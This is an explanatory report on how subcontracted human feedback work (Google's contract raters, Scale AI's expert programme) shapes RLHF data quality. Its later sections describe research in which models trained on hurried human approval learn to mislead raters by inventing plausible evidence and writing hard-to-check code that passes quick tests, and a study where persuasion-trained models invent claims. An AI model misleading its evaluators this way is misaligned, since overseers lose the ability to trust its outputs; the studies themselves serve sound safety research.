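# How Subcontracting Affects the Quality and Integrity of Human Feedback Data

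## How human feedback trains a model, and who stands between the lab and the rater

Human feedback data is the record of human judgments that AI companies use to shape how a language model behaves. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. After this training, it can write fluently, but it tends to continue a question with more text instead of answering it. The company that builds the model (the lab) therefore pays people to write good answers and to compare and grade the model's answers, then trains the model on the results.

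Few raters, the people who produce feedback data, work for the lab. Most find their tasks through vendors, companies such as Scale AI or Mercor that recruit raters and sell the data they produce, or through firms and platforms below the vendors. Every firm, platform, recruiter or informal middleman between the lab and the rater is a subcontracting layer. How these layers affect data quality depends partly on what raters produce and how training uses it.

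### What raters produce

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides data work into labelling (such as drawing a box around a pedestrian in a photograph), evaluation and production. Chatbots depend mostly on evaluation, in which raters judge answers, and production, in which they write them.

OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and how OpenAI then trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking breaks down into preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one. Nine ranked answers give 36 pairs,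 so one careless ranking can add up to 36 wrong labels to the data.

The effect was large for such a small workforce. On OpenAI's test prompts, raters preferred answers from a model trained with human feedback that had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Raters also grade single answers. OpenAI's contractors scored overall quality from 1 to 7 and marked whether an answer ignored the instruction, made things up or gave harmful advice. A more recent practice is to split the grade into a rubric, a list of separate criteria for one prompt. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on 402 prompts, each with four to nine yes-or-no criteria prepared by experts.

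### From a label to a training signal

Preference pairs usually do their work through a reward model. This is a language model with its final part changed so that it puts out a single number, a score, for a prompt and an answer. Labs fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into the probability of a choice. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is:

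P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference s(A) − s(B). It equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. A lead of three points raises that to about 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give about 73%.

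Training adjusts the reward model's scores to fit the raters' choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, defines the penalty for each pair as the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A. A three-point lead for A would reduce it to 0.05, so training widens the gap between the scores. If the rater meant to pick A but clicked B, training moves the scores in the wrong direction.

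The training formula has no term for the rater. A training record consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Unless the lab adds a weighting, a physician who read both answers closely counts as much as someone who read neither.

Once the reward model is ready, the lab uses it to score new answers from the chatbot, then uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point. For this stage, Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model applies the raters' judgments, including their mistakes, to answers that no rater has read.

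*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that needs no separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more probable it is under the current chatbot than under the chatbot's starting version. Training applies the Bradley–Terry formula to those scores, so each preference pair adjusts the chatbot directly.

When training uses a rubric instead, a language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and a program combines the verdicts into one score, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every criterion has a weight, and some weights are negative, so an answer scores higher if it avoids a listed fault. When people write the criteria, their influence is more concentrated than when they compare answers, because one badly worded criterion affects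 the score of every answer the model tries for that prompt.

Labs can also have a language model produce the preference labels. Lambert puts the price of a human label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and the price of one from a capable model at less than a cent. Leading labs still buy human preferences and, by Lambert's account, regard them as a competitive advantage. The price difference also gives raters who are paid for human labels an obvious reason to let a chatbot do the task.

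### One task on its way down the chain

In 2022, OpenAI found contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelance marketplace, but it tested and trained them itself and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Many later projects have less direct contact with their raters. *InterMT* (2025), a set of human judgments on conversations that mix text and images, used an annotation company to run the whole process, so its researchers had no direct contact with the raters.

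In a hypothetical example of a longer chain, a lab wants to know which of two answers about blood-pressure medicine is better. Its researchers generate the answers with their current model, write guidelines and sign a contract with a vendor. According to Lambert, a small contract of this sort is worth about $500,000 and lasts six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyers expect to throw away more of the early batches while both sides are still working out what the lab wants.

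The vendor loads the task onto its own work platform, which may have a different name. Scale AI owns Outlier (Arends, 2026, *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*) and has also run a platform called Remotasks. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* cites a 2023 investigation by The Verge, a technology news site, in which Kenyan raters on Remotasks did not know that it belonged to Scale AI. The same explainer mentions an allegation that the vendor Surge AI owns the site DataAnnotation.

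The platform now needs people who know some medicine. It may advertise through a company that recruits AI trainers, such as Mindrift. The Pulitzer Center, which funds investigative journalism, counted more than 5,770 job advertisements that Mindrift placed on the hiring site Workable in about four months. The platform may instead send the work to an outsourcing firm with its own offices and staff, such as Sama in Nairobi. Arends reports that in some chains, contracts then pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines.

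A rater opens the task, reads the two answers and picks one. In some cases, an unofficial worker does this using the rater's verified account. A reviewer, usually another contractor, may check the choice and approve it or send it back. The vendor then delivers the choice to the lab along with thousands of others.

This chain combines links documented at different companies, and many tasks skip some of them. The American telecommunications union CWA, which writes of "long chains of suppliers and online platforms", gives a real example of a shorter chain, in which a worker at the vendor Telus rates Google's search results.

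### How many intermediaries there are

In March 2026 SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that studies multinational companies, published Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, which found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 intermediaries for data work. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, though much of the work takes place in poorer countries.

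Silva relied on press reports, union statements and company publications, and says the list is probably incomplete, so the figure is best read as a minimum. It also covers data work of every kind, including labels for self-driving cars. And it measures how many suppliers a company uses side by side, not how many layers a single task passes through. A lab with only one vendor might still be five steps away from its raters. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count of layers.

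Part of the reason is secrecy. Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used, according to Silva, and Tech Policy Press reports that large companies usually keep this secret. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families from five companies. Most of it described the form of the preference data, with few details of how the companies chose and trained the people who supplied it.

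### What an added layer might do to the data

An extra layer of subcontracting could make the data worse in at least three ways. Instructions and questions could get lost between the lab and the rater, pay could come to reward volume over care, and the lab could lose track of who did the work. These are plausible hypotheses, and recent incidents and experiments provide evidence of varying strength about them.

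Instructions may get lost when other firms stand between the lab and the rater. At OpenAI, contractors shared a chat room with the people who would use their labels, so they could ask whether a cautious answer should beat a complete one. With a vendor, a platform and an outsourcing firm in between, the question has to pass up through each of them and the answer back down, while the rater keeps working. Privacy International describes raters who worked on projects with code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst", did not know what their labels would train, and received conflicting instructions, such as on whether a shirt's reflection in a mirror counts as a shirt. Ahmad (2026), in *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy*, adds that non-disclosure agreements restrict information about the work and the company behind it. However, intermediaries need not do harm. The *InterMT*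 team gave its annotation company detailed guidelines and paid above the industry average to attract qualified people. A specialist firm may well train raters better than a research team would.

*TRUST* (2026), a proposal for a decentralised marketplace for labels, asserts that payment per label "incentivizes speed over quality". The paper is promoting a rival system and assumes this point, so it is weak evidence. Still, a rater who earns a fixed sum per task can double their hourly wage by halving the time spent on each one, and each layer that keeps a share of the lab's payment leaves less for the rater. Silva reports that the large technology companies press vendors on price and deadlines, and that a single client can account for as much as 48% of a vendor's revenue, which makes the pressure hard to resist. However, crowdwork platforms often pay only if the client approves the work, which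 gives raters a reason to be careful if the client's checks distinguish good work from bad.

A batch of labels looks much the same whoever made it, and *TRUST* names the buyer's inability to judge quality before purchase as a basic fault of the market. But subcontracting does not always stop the client from seeing how the work is done. A former Sama worker, identified by a pseudonym, told Arends that staff on Meta's projects worked entirely in Meta's own software, and that Meta's tracking system recorded productivity and bathroom breaks. This is one person's account, and neither company replied to Arends's request for comment. If it is accurate, a client can monitor work done through a contractor, so a client's lack of oversight is partly a choice.

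Raters whom a lab hires directly also get tired, misread guidelines and cut corners, so bad data from a long chain of subcontractors does not by itself show that subcontracting caused the problem. Stronger evidence comes from comparisons that keep the task the same and vary the pay, the checks or the number of intermediaries. Most of what the public knows about real vendors comes from journalists who rely on leaked documents and anonymous workers. Their reporting can establish that something happened, but it seldom shows how much of the data was affected. Controlled experiments can measure how bad labels affect a model, but the researchers have usually corrupted those labels on purpose.

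### Kinds of damage, and kinds of error

The damage takes several forms. In careless work, the right person does the task but without the attention it needs, skimming answers, skipping instructions or choosing by rule of thumb. Hidden chatbot use means that a rater uses a language model, without disclosing it, for work that the lab bought as human. False identity means that the person doing the task is not who the lab or vendor believes, whether in name, country or qualifications.

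Problems with labels call for different remedies depending on their cause. Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with annotation experience, use "error" for a failure to follow instructions. They distinguish error from problems with who or what produced the label, such as a machine's judgment in a task meant to record human preferences. Such a label is the wrong measurement even if it looks sensible. They also treat ambiguity, where the instructions do not settle the answer, as a separate problem. A manager who mistakes ambiguity for carelessness and dismisses the raters will have the same problem with their replacements.

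How raters' mistakes affect the trained model depends largely on whether they lean in one direction. If raters accidentally choose the worse answer in one comparison out of five, the error is random. The better answer still wins four times out of five, so with enough comparisons the reward model can learn the right order despite the weaker signal. Hurried raters who tend to pick the longer answer introduce systematic error, which leans the same way across many labels. More data then strengthens the reward model's preference for long answers, and reinforcement learning produces a long-winded chatbot.

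The noise rate, which is the share of labels that favor the wrong response, does not distinguish between the two. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports a rate of 20 to 40% for commonly used preference pairs, measured against a standard such as expert judgment.

Vendors and labs often look for bad labels by checking whether raters agree. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair of responses had one right answer and raters erred independently, an error rate of about 16% per rater would produce that figure. But some of the disagreement surely reflects honest differences of taste. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, because, as Harvey and colleagues point out, raters can share a mistaken assumption or misread a vague instruction in the same way.

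Hidden chatbot use makes this problem worse. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while synthetic (model-generated) data is "low-noise and high-bias". If three raters separately paste the same pair of responses into the same chatbot, they will probably return the same label, and a vendor that checks only for agreement will take them for careful raters.

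## Time limits and unfamiliar topics: contract raters of Google's chatbot, 2023–2025

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in 2023 and renamed it Gemini the next year. Vendors such as Appen, Accenture and GlobalLogic supplied thousands of raters to judge and improve its answers. Some raters told journalists and a labour union that they had too little time to check answers, and that many answers dealt with subjects they did not know. Nobody in these accounts accuses the raters of cheating, but an honest rater with three minutes and no medical training may still mislabel an answer about medicine, and many such raters may err in the same direction.

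### Three minutes to check an answer

Bloomberg published the fullest account from 2023, *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), which drew on internal documents and interviews with contract workers. Six of the workers said their tasks had grown in number and complexity as Google raced OpenAI. Some deadlines were as short as three minutes. Insider, a business news site, reported limits of between 60 seconds and several minutes, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*. One rater described the problem to Insider as "three hours of research to complete a 60-second task". Raters said they guessed when they had no time to find out which of two answers was better.

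Ed Stackhouse, an Appen worker with ten years' experience rating for Google, wrote in a statement published by the Alphabet Workers Union that raters often had two or three minutes for a task that took ten minutes to verify. In May 2023, Stackhouse also wrote to Congress, warning that the pace could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product.

The tasks required a lot of reading. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* describes one that gave the rater a user's question, the chatbot's answer, and several target sentences with their sources. Google warned in its instructions that the answers might misrepresent those sources, so a careful rater had to read the sources too.

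Google's guidelines were also hard to reconcile with one another. Raters had to make sure that an answer contained no "inaccurate, deceptive, or misleading information", but they were to judge this from "current knowledge or quick web search". Google also told them that they did not need to perform "a rigorous fact check" when rating helpfulness. In one worked example, an answer about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, and Google classed the error as minor. This is defensible, because someone who asks who Michael Jackson is loses little by a wrong film date. But it means that some of the haste was deliberate, since Google had decided that raters did not need to verify every fact for this rating.

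### Subjects the rater does not know

The same approach is riskier when the answer concerns a drug. The workers who spoke to Alba had no specific expertise in the subjects they assessed, which ranged from medication doses to state laws. Their instructions included an example about the evidence for the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. One Appen rater had to compare two answers about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care and grade them for helpfulness and relevance.

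Google originally instructed raters at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi, to skip tasks if they lacked "critical expertise" in a field such as coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* recounts a December 2024 TechCrunch report, based on internal guidance TechCrunch had seen, that Google had withdrawn this option. The new rule, which Android Authority quotes, barred raters from skipping prompts that needed "specialized domain knowledge" and required them to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand".

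One argument for such a rule is that if raters skip every hard prompt, the hardest prompts may end up with few ratings or none. A layperson can also still tell whether an answer about chemotherapy is readable and addresses the question. But if that partial judgment is recorded only as a single overall score, the reward model is trained without any indication that the rater understood the answer's tone but not its pharmacology. A lab could limit the damage by recording when raters work outside their field and giving those labels less weight.

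Workers with specialist knowledge did not necessarily get tasks that used it. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, a worker with a doctorate said that recruiters had wanted experts in particular areas of biology, but that those experts did the same work as everyone else on all but one task. If that is typical, some of the ignorance reflected in the data comes from how vendors assign tasks and would persist even if they hired more specialists.

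Complaints about speed and expertise continued in 2025, when the Guardian investigated GlobalLogic's work for Google. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, one rater told the newspaper about being pressured to work faster while handling sensitive medical topics, including chemotherapy for bladder cancer. The rater imagined someone who had just been diagnosed sitting in a car and searching for the text on the rater's screen.

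### What Google and the vendors replied

Google told Alba that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may not have been rating for accuracy, but for tone, presentation and other qualities. A few minutes can be enough to judge those qualities. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in preference models, gives three to four minutes as the expected time for paid raters to evaluate chatbot answers and write a detailed justification. But Google's own guidelines asked raters to look out for inaccurate information, and workers said that they frequently had to decide whether answers contained verifiable evidence, for which three minutes is much less likely to be enough.

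Google also said that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and were only one of several ways in which it promoted accuracy. In 2025, a spokesperson similarly told the Guardian that the ratings help Google measure how well its systems work. If Google used the ratings only for measurement, the chatbot was not trained on bad ratings, but they could still mislead engineers choosing between two versions of the model. Google's 2023 statement also described the ratings as feedback "to improve these models", so some may have been used to train a reward model. Stackhouse believed that the raters were indispensable to training, but a rater at Appen could not see what happened to a label after submitting it.

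Google disputed the raters' claim that an AI system flagged them for exceeding time targets, and said that Appen was responsible for performance reviews. It also said that its suppliers, as the employers, determine hours, tasks and working conditions. Appen did not respond to Alba, and Accenture said that it does not comment on work for clients. The contractors told Alba that they heard about the AI work only through their employer, and that their only channel to Google was a comments box on each task. A rater who thought three minutes was too short for a question about drug doses could therefore complain to the vendor, which had not written the guidelines, or leave a comment that Google might not read.

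### How common the complaint is

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Scale AI's work for Google was a separate programme. The two groups found respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. The sample also includes content moderators and people who rate search results. The survey can't be used to estimate how common a problem is among Google's chatbot raters or among raters worldwide.

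Time pressure was common among respondents. 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of that group felt that this was often too little time to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally because the time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. Skipping is thus one way raters keep bad labels out of the data, so a rule that restricts it removes a safeguard, even if the rule is meant only for tasks on unfamiliar topics.

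According to the report's summary, 87% of workers are "regularly" given tasks without adequate training, but that figure includes everyone except the 13% who answered "never". A more informative figure is the 46% who met such tasks several times a week or more. A further 37% met them at least once a month. Only 15% called their training highly effective. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said raters had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover the range of answers they had to judge.

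The interviews also suggest how a layer of subcontracting can shorten the time per task. GlobalLogic employs some raters itself and finds others through at least seven staffing firms. A worker at one of these firms, Digitive, did fact-checking all day with five minutes per task. Another Digitive worker recalled a meeting at which the man in charge of rating projects for Google told raters to get their times down or lose their jobs, because "we don't have this project yet". This account rests on one worker's memory, but if it is accurate, the pressure came at least partly from competition for the contract. A supplier trying to win work has a reason to promise speeds that its raters cannot reach while working carefully.

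None of this shows how many labels were wrong, and nobody has published error rates for Google's raters from before and after a time limit or the skipping rule changed. Even if errors rose, the rule changes might not be the cause, because the chatbot's answers and the mix of topics changed over the same years. Google could better estimate the effect by having specialists regrade, without a deadline, a sample of the same kinds of task from each period.

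### Why hurried errors lean one way

If raters without time or knowledge tossed a coin, their errors would partly cancel out. But people who cannot check an answer still have something to go on. They can see at a glance whether it is fluent, long, well laid out and sure of itself. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or wordy. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

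Checking for specific errors also affects the overall grade a rater gives. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of raters to check answers for specific errors and grade their overall quality, and another group only to grade overall quality. The first group's overall grades followed the errors more closely. The experiment did not vary the time raters had, but if checking for errors gives them more weight in the grade, a deadline too short for checking probably reduces that weight.

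A made-up example shows how much the choice of shortcut matters. Suppose two groups of raters compare pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong. In 80% of the pairs, the correct answer sounds more confident. Both groups have time to check the facts in 40% of the pairs, and they always choose correctly when they do. In the rest, the first group guesses at random and the second picks the answer that sounds more confident.

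| | Random guessers | Raters who trust confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all labels that are wrong (noise rate) | 30% | 12% |
| How often two raters agree | 58% | 90% |
| Correct answer chosen when the wrong one sounds more confident | 70% | 40% |

The second group, the raters who trust confidence, looks far better to a vendor than the random guessers because its noise rate is lower and its raters agree nine times out of ten. But when the more confident answer is wrong, the second group prefers it. The Bradley–Terry formula, fitted to those pairs alone, scores the correct answer 0.85 points above the wrong one for the random guessers and 0.41 points below it for the second group.

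If reinforcement learning rewards a confident tone whether or not the facts are right, the chatbot can score higher by sounding surer without learning any more medicine. Pairs in which the wrong answer sounds better were a minority when the raters worked, but they may then become more common in its output.

### An experiment with timed raters

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which take roughly 15 minutes to read. Thirty-five raters hired through Upwork could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students with Python experience had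 ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the code and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

The experiment compared each model before and after reinforcement learning, on 250 questions per task. For the reading task, the researchers trained the model in two ways. One used a general reward model, built from the votes of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The other used a reward model built for this task from human judgments made without a time limit. For programming, the researchers observed that raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate this, they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest of the benchmark's tests for that problem, out of an average of 34. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as closely as the raters' verdicts correlated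 with one another (0.63).

After training, raters approved more of the output in all three versions, although correctness barely improved. They also made more mistakes.

| Task and reward used in training | Rise in approval, percentage points | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
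| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the task-specific version, raters who read the trained model's arguments were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than choosing between the two answers at random.

They put in as much effort after the model was trained as before. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both times, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). They had also been screened. The researchers hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for programming, then dropped 10 from each group after a trial for agreeing blindly with the model, being careless or submitting what looked like ChatGPT's work.

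The trained models had become better at passing the checks that raters had time to make. In the reading task, the model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In programming, it wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so raters relied on running a few tests. One faulty program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. When the researchers instead rewarded the models only for correct output, correctness rose and raters accepted far fewer additional errors. This suggests that the shortcut in the reward caused much of the increase in accepted errors.

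The experiment has two limitations as evidence about Google's raters. Every rater on a task had the same time limit, so the experiment cannot show how many errors an extra five minutes would have prevented. Also, the people whose labels were used to train the reward models did not have a three-minute deadline. The programming version is closest to the situation at Google because its reward explicitly imitated a quick human check.

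### The dispute over the result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged the reading half of the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a review published in 2026, they examined the original paper's code and concluded that serious bugs may explain much of the effect. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that this experiment provides little evidence of how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

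The program cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before the model being trained read it. Chandna and colleagues estimate that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories no longer held enough information to answer the question, so the model usually could not know the right answer. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument. Without the story, it could never check which answer was right, and it could reward little except persuasiveness.

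The three then reran the version with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the model and its judge, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the study with human raters.

In one check, they kept the newer model and prompts but removed the full stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original model learned so little. It cannot fully explain why accuracy fell in the original setup, although their summary attributes the fall entirely to missing information. The change of model or of prompts must have helped prevent the fall.

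Wen and colleagues told the critics that the reward models' flaws were intentional, since human raters also work with limited information. The critics point out that the paper never mentions this, and readers took it as a test of standard training. Yet the defence fits the Google case fairly well, because a judge that never sees the story is in much the same position as a rater who has no time to open the source or could not understand it. On this reading, the original result is a warning about judges who cannot use the evidence, and the corrected run is encouraging, because a reward model trained on ordinary human preferences favoured correct answers once it had the text to check them against.

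The programming result is more reliable but still has weaknesses. About a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short, and a cap on the length of the model's programs may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues suspect this inflated the effect but did not test it.

More recent work supports the general mechanism without settling the dispute. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded two small models solely for changing the belief of a "receiver". After 100 steps of training against a stubborn receiver, the models' invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The study did not involve hurried raters, and few labs would choose persuasion as their only goal. But a lab that pays raters to judge accuracy and gives them too little time to check the facts may be unintentionally rewarding persuasion.

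## Spam in Scale AI's expert programme for Google, 2023–2024

Google also paid Scale AI for feedback on its chatbot, and the complaints about that work go beyond haste and ignorance. In June 2025, Blum's article for the business magazine Inc., *Scale AI's efforts to train Google's Gemini were flooded with "spammy behavior"*, used internal Scale documents and interviews with former workers to report that unqualified raters had filled an expert programme with shoddy work. Scale replied that it had removed the spam before delivery. If that is true, the spam wasted Scale's money but did Google's models little harm. The harm depends mainly on how much spam got past Scale's checks.

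### A programme for experts

Scale called the programme Bulba Experts and was supposed to staff it with authorities in the relevant fields. The work often required an advanced degree. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, a detailed account of Blum's findings, dates the spam to between March 2023 and April 2024.

In principle, an expert programme avoids giving raters subjects they don't know, which Google's other contract raters complained about, and buyers pay extra for that. By 2025, one annotation could cost as much as $100, according to Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters report. But a lab probably also trusts an expert's label more, so a false expert is worse than an admitted layperson, whose labels the lab can discount.

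The raters who submitted the spam came through Scale's own platforms, Remotasks and Outlier. Remotasks began as a site where people drew boxes around stop signs and traffic cones for makers of self-driving cars, according to *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 feature in The Verge. Scale launched Outlier in 2023. Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, reports that the freelance journalist Eliza Partika found Outlier through a LinkedIn post in spring 2024 and then rated chatbot answers against a rubric, mostly in 30-minute blocks, for about $17 to $20 an hour. Nothing links Partika to Bulba Experts or to poor work, but her case shows an ordinary way to become a rater, which was to answer an online advertisement, complete some onboarding and then do paid tasks from home.

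### What counted as spam

Scale's documents described the spam as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

Gibberish is the least dangerous of these kinds of spam because any reviewer who reads the language can recognise it, and a simple program could reject much of it. False information is harder to catch because the reviewer has to know the subject or look it up. Honest raters also make factual errors, especially outside their field. If Scale's staff counted every such error as spam, they grouped honest mistakes with fraud, and removing cheats would not prevent those mistakes.

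The "GPT-generated thought processes" are a case of hidden chatbot use. A thought process here is presumably the rater's written reasoning behind an answer. Labs want this reasoning because a model can learn to imitate the steps an expert takes (Perrigo, 2025, *How Meta's $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry*). A rater who pastes in ChatGPT's reasoning is passing off a competitor's output to Google as an expert's thinking. The text will usually be fluent and well organised, so a reviewer who checks only whether it makes sense will approve it.

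### Unverified degrees and paid spam

A former queue manager at Remotasks, who reviewed and approved raters' work, told Blum that Scale did no background checks. Clients asked for people with certain degrees, the manager said, but nobody verified that the raters had them. A former rater said that many people lacked the degrees the work required, and that Scale "just hired everybody who could breathe".

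Business Insider's *Scale AI lost its focus on product, says Mercor's CEO* reports that Scale later advertised rates of $30 to $50 an hour for experts in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and $15 to $30 for generalists. If the gap was similar in 2023, a rater could nearly double their wage by inventing a degree.

The queue manager also recalled that Scale's Allocations team, which assigned raters to work, once "dumped 800 spammers" on the manager's team, where they spammed every task. The figure comes from memory, and the proportion of spammers can't be calculated without the size of the team. It is also unclear how anyone knew that all 800 were spammers. Scale may have knowingly reassigned people it should have removed, or its screening may have missed them until the manager saw their work.

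Former workers said many spammers were still paid because it was nearly impossible to catch them all. Some spammers whom Scale removed came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location. People could also get access by buying Outlier accounts.

### How Scale tried to stop it

Scale's most basic defence against spam was to have people review the work, but the queue manager said there were too few reviewers to track down everyone who submitted garbage. In a hypothetical case where 800 new raters each submit five tasks a day and a proper check takes ten minutes, checking everything would take about 667 hours a day, or the full working day of about 83 reviewers. A vendor with fewer reviewers must check only a sample or check faster, and a fast check will catch gibberish but not errors in chemistry. Reviewers also need the expertise that the raters claim to have, so a vendor that struggles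 to find real experts for the tasks will also struggle to find them for the reviews.

Contributors submitted so much machine-written text that supervisors were advised to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a tool that estimates whether a chatbot wrote a text. Such detectors miss some chatbot text and mistakenly flag some human writing. They also cannot catch a rater who asks ChatGPT which of two answers is better and then clicks on that answer, because there is no text to analyse. They can therefore help protect preference labels only if raters also have to explain their choices.

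Scale's memos and guidelines also provided for rejecting or removing raters from whole countries, among them Egypt, Pakistan, Venezuela and Kenya, where Scale also closed Remotasks. Such a rule is quick and easy to apply, and it will reduce spam if spammers are concentrated in a few places. But it is a crude way to separate honest raters from dishonest ones. Suppose that 1,000 raters live in an excluded country and 300 of them are spammers. The rule shuts out 700 honest raters. If half of the spammers then return through a VPN and the honest raters do not, the country's remaining raters are 150 spammers working under false locations.

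The queue manager also complained that the raters were often not native English speakers. That matters much less for a task about medicine than for one about English style, because a Kenyan physician would be a better choice for the medical task than a native speaker without a degree. Verifying degrees would have addressed the clients' actual requirement.

Scale also kept lists of individual suspects. In June 2025, Business Insider found 85 Google Docs files, totalling thousands of pages, that Scale had left open to anyone with the link, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Some were spreadsheets that labelled some workers as cheating and listed others as mistakenly banned. Scale's checks therefore erred in both directions, since some spammers kept their pay while some raters lost their work by mistake. The list of mistaken bans shows that Scale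 had noticed at least some of its errors.

The files came from projects for several clients, including Google, Meta and xAI, so the lists may not concern Bulba Experts. A "cheating" label also proves little without supporting evidence. The open files were themselves a weakness, because at least seven were confidential instruction manuals for Google's work, which could have helped someone pass as a careful rater. Outsiders could also edit some of the files.

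Scale has since tried monitoring workers more closely. Workers told Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, about software that tracks their activity and takes screenshots during tasks. Another source said the software was meant to ensure accurate payment. Screenshots might reveal a chatbot open in another window, but they would not show one used on the rater's phone.

### When ChatGPT was part of the job

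The people who ran Google's projects knew about some of the ChatGPT use on them. Press reports describe a project in which raters used ChatGPT's answers as a benchmark when they rewrote Bard's. Scale and Google both denied that ChatGPT's answers were used to train Google's models.

Raters who secretly paste in a chatbot's reasoning deceive the buyer. But counting every trace of ChatGPT in the project files as cheating will overestimate how much occurred, because raters who compare two chatbots on instruction are doing their job. Comparing a product with a competitor is a normal way to find out where it falls short.

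The denial does not rule out indirect influence. Someone who reads ChatGPT's answer before improving Bard's may well borrow its structure, and perhaps its factual claims, including any that are wrong. Because a person would have written the new answer, Google could train on it without training on anything ChatGPT wrote. A researcher could measure the effect by asking two groups to rewrite the same Bard answers, showing ChatGPT's versions to only one group, and comparing how closely each group's rewrites resemble those versions.

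### Whether the spam reached Google

A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the magazine's story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents show Scale had "safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers".

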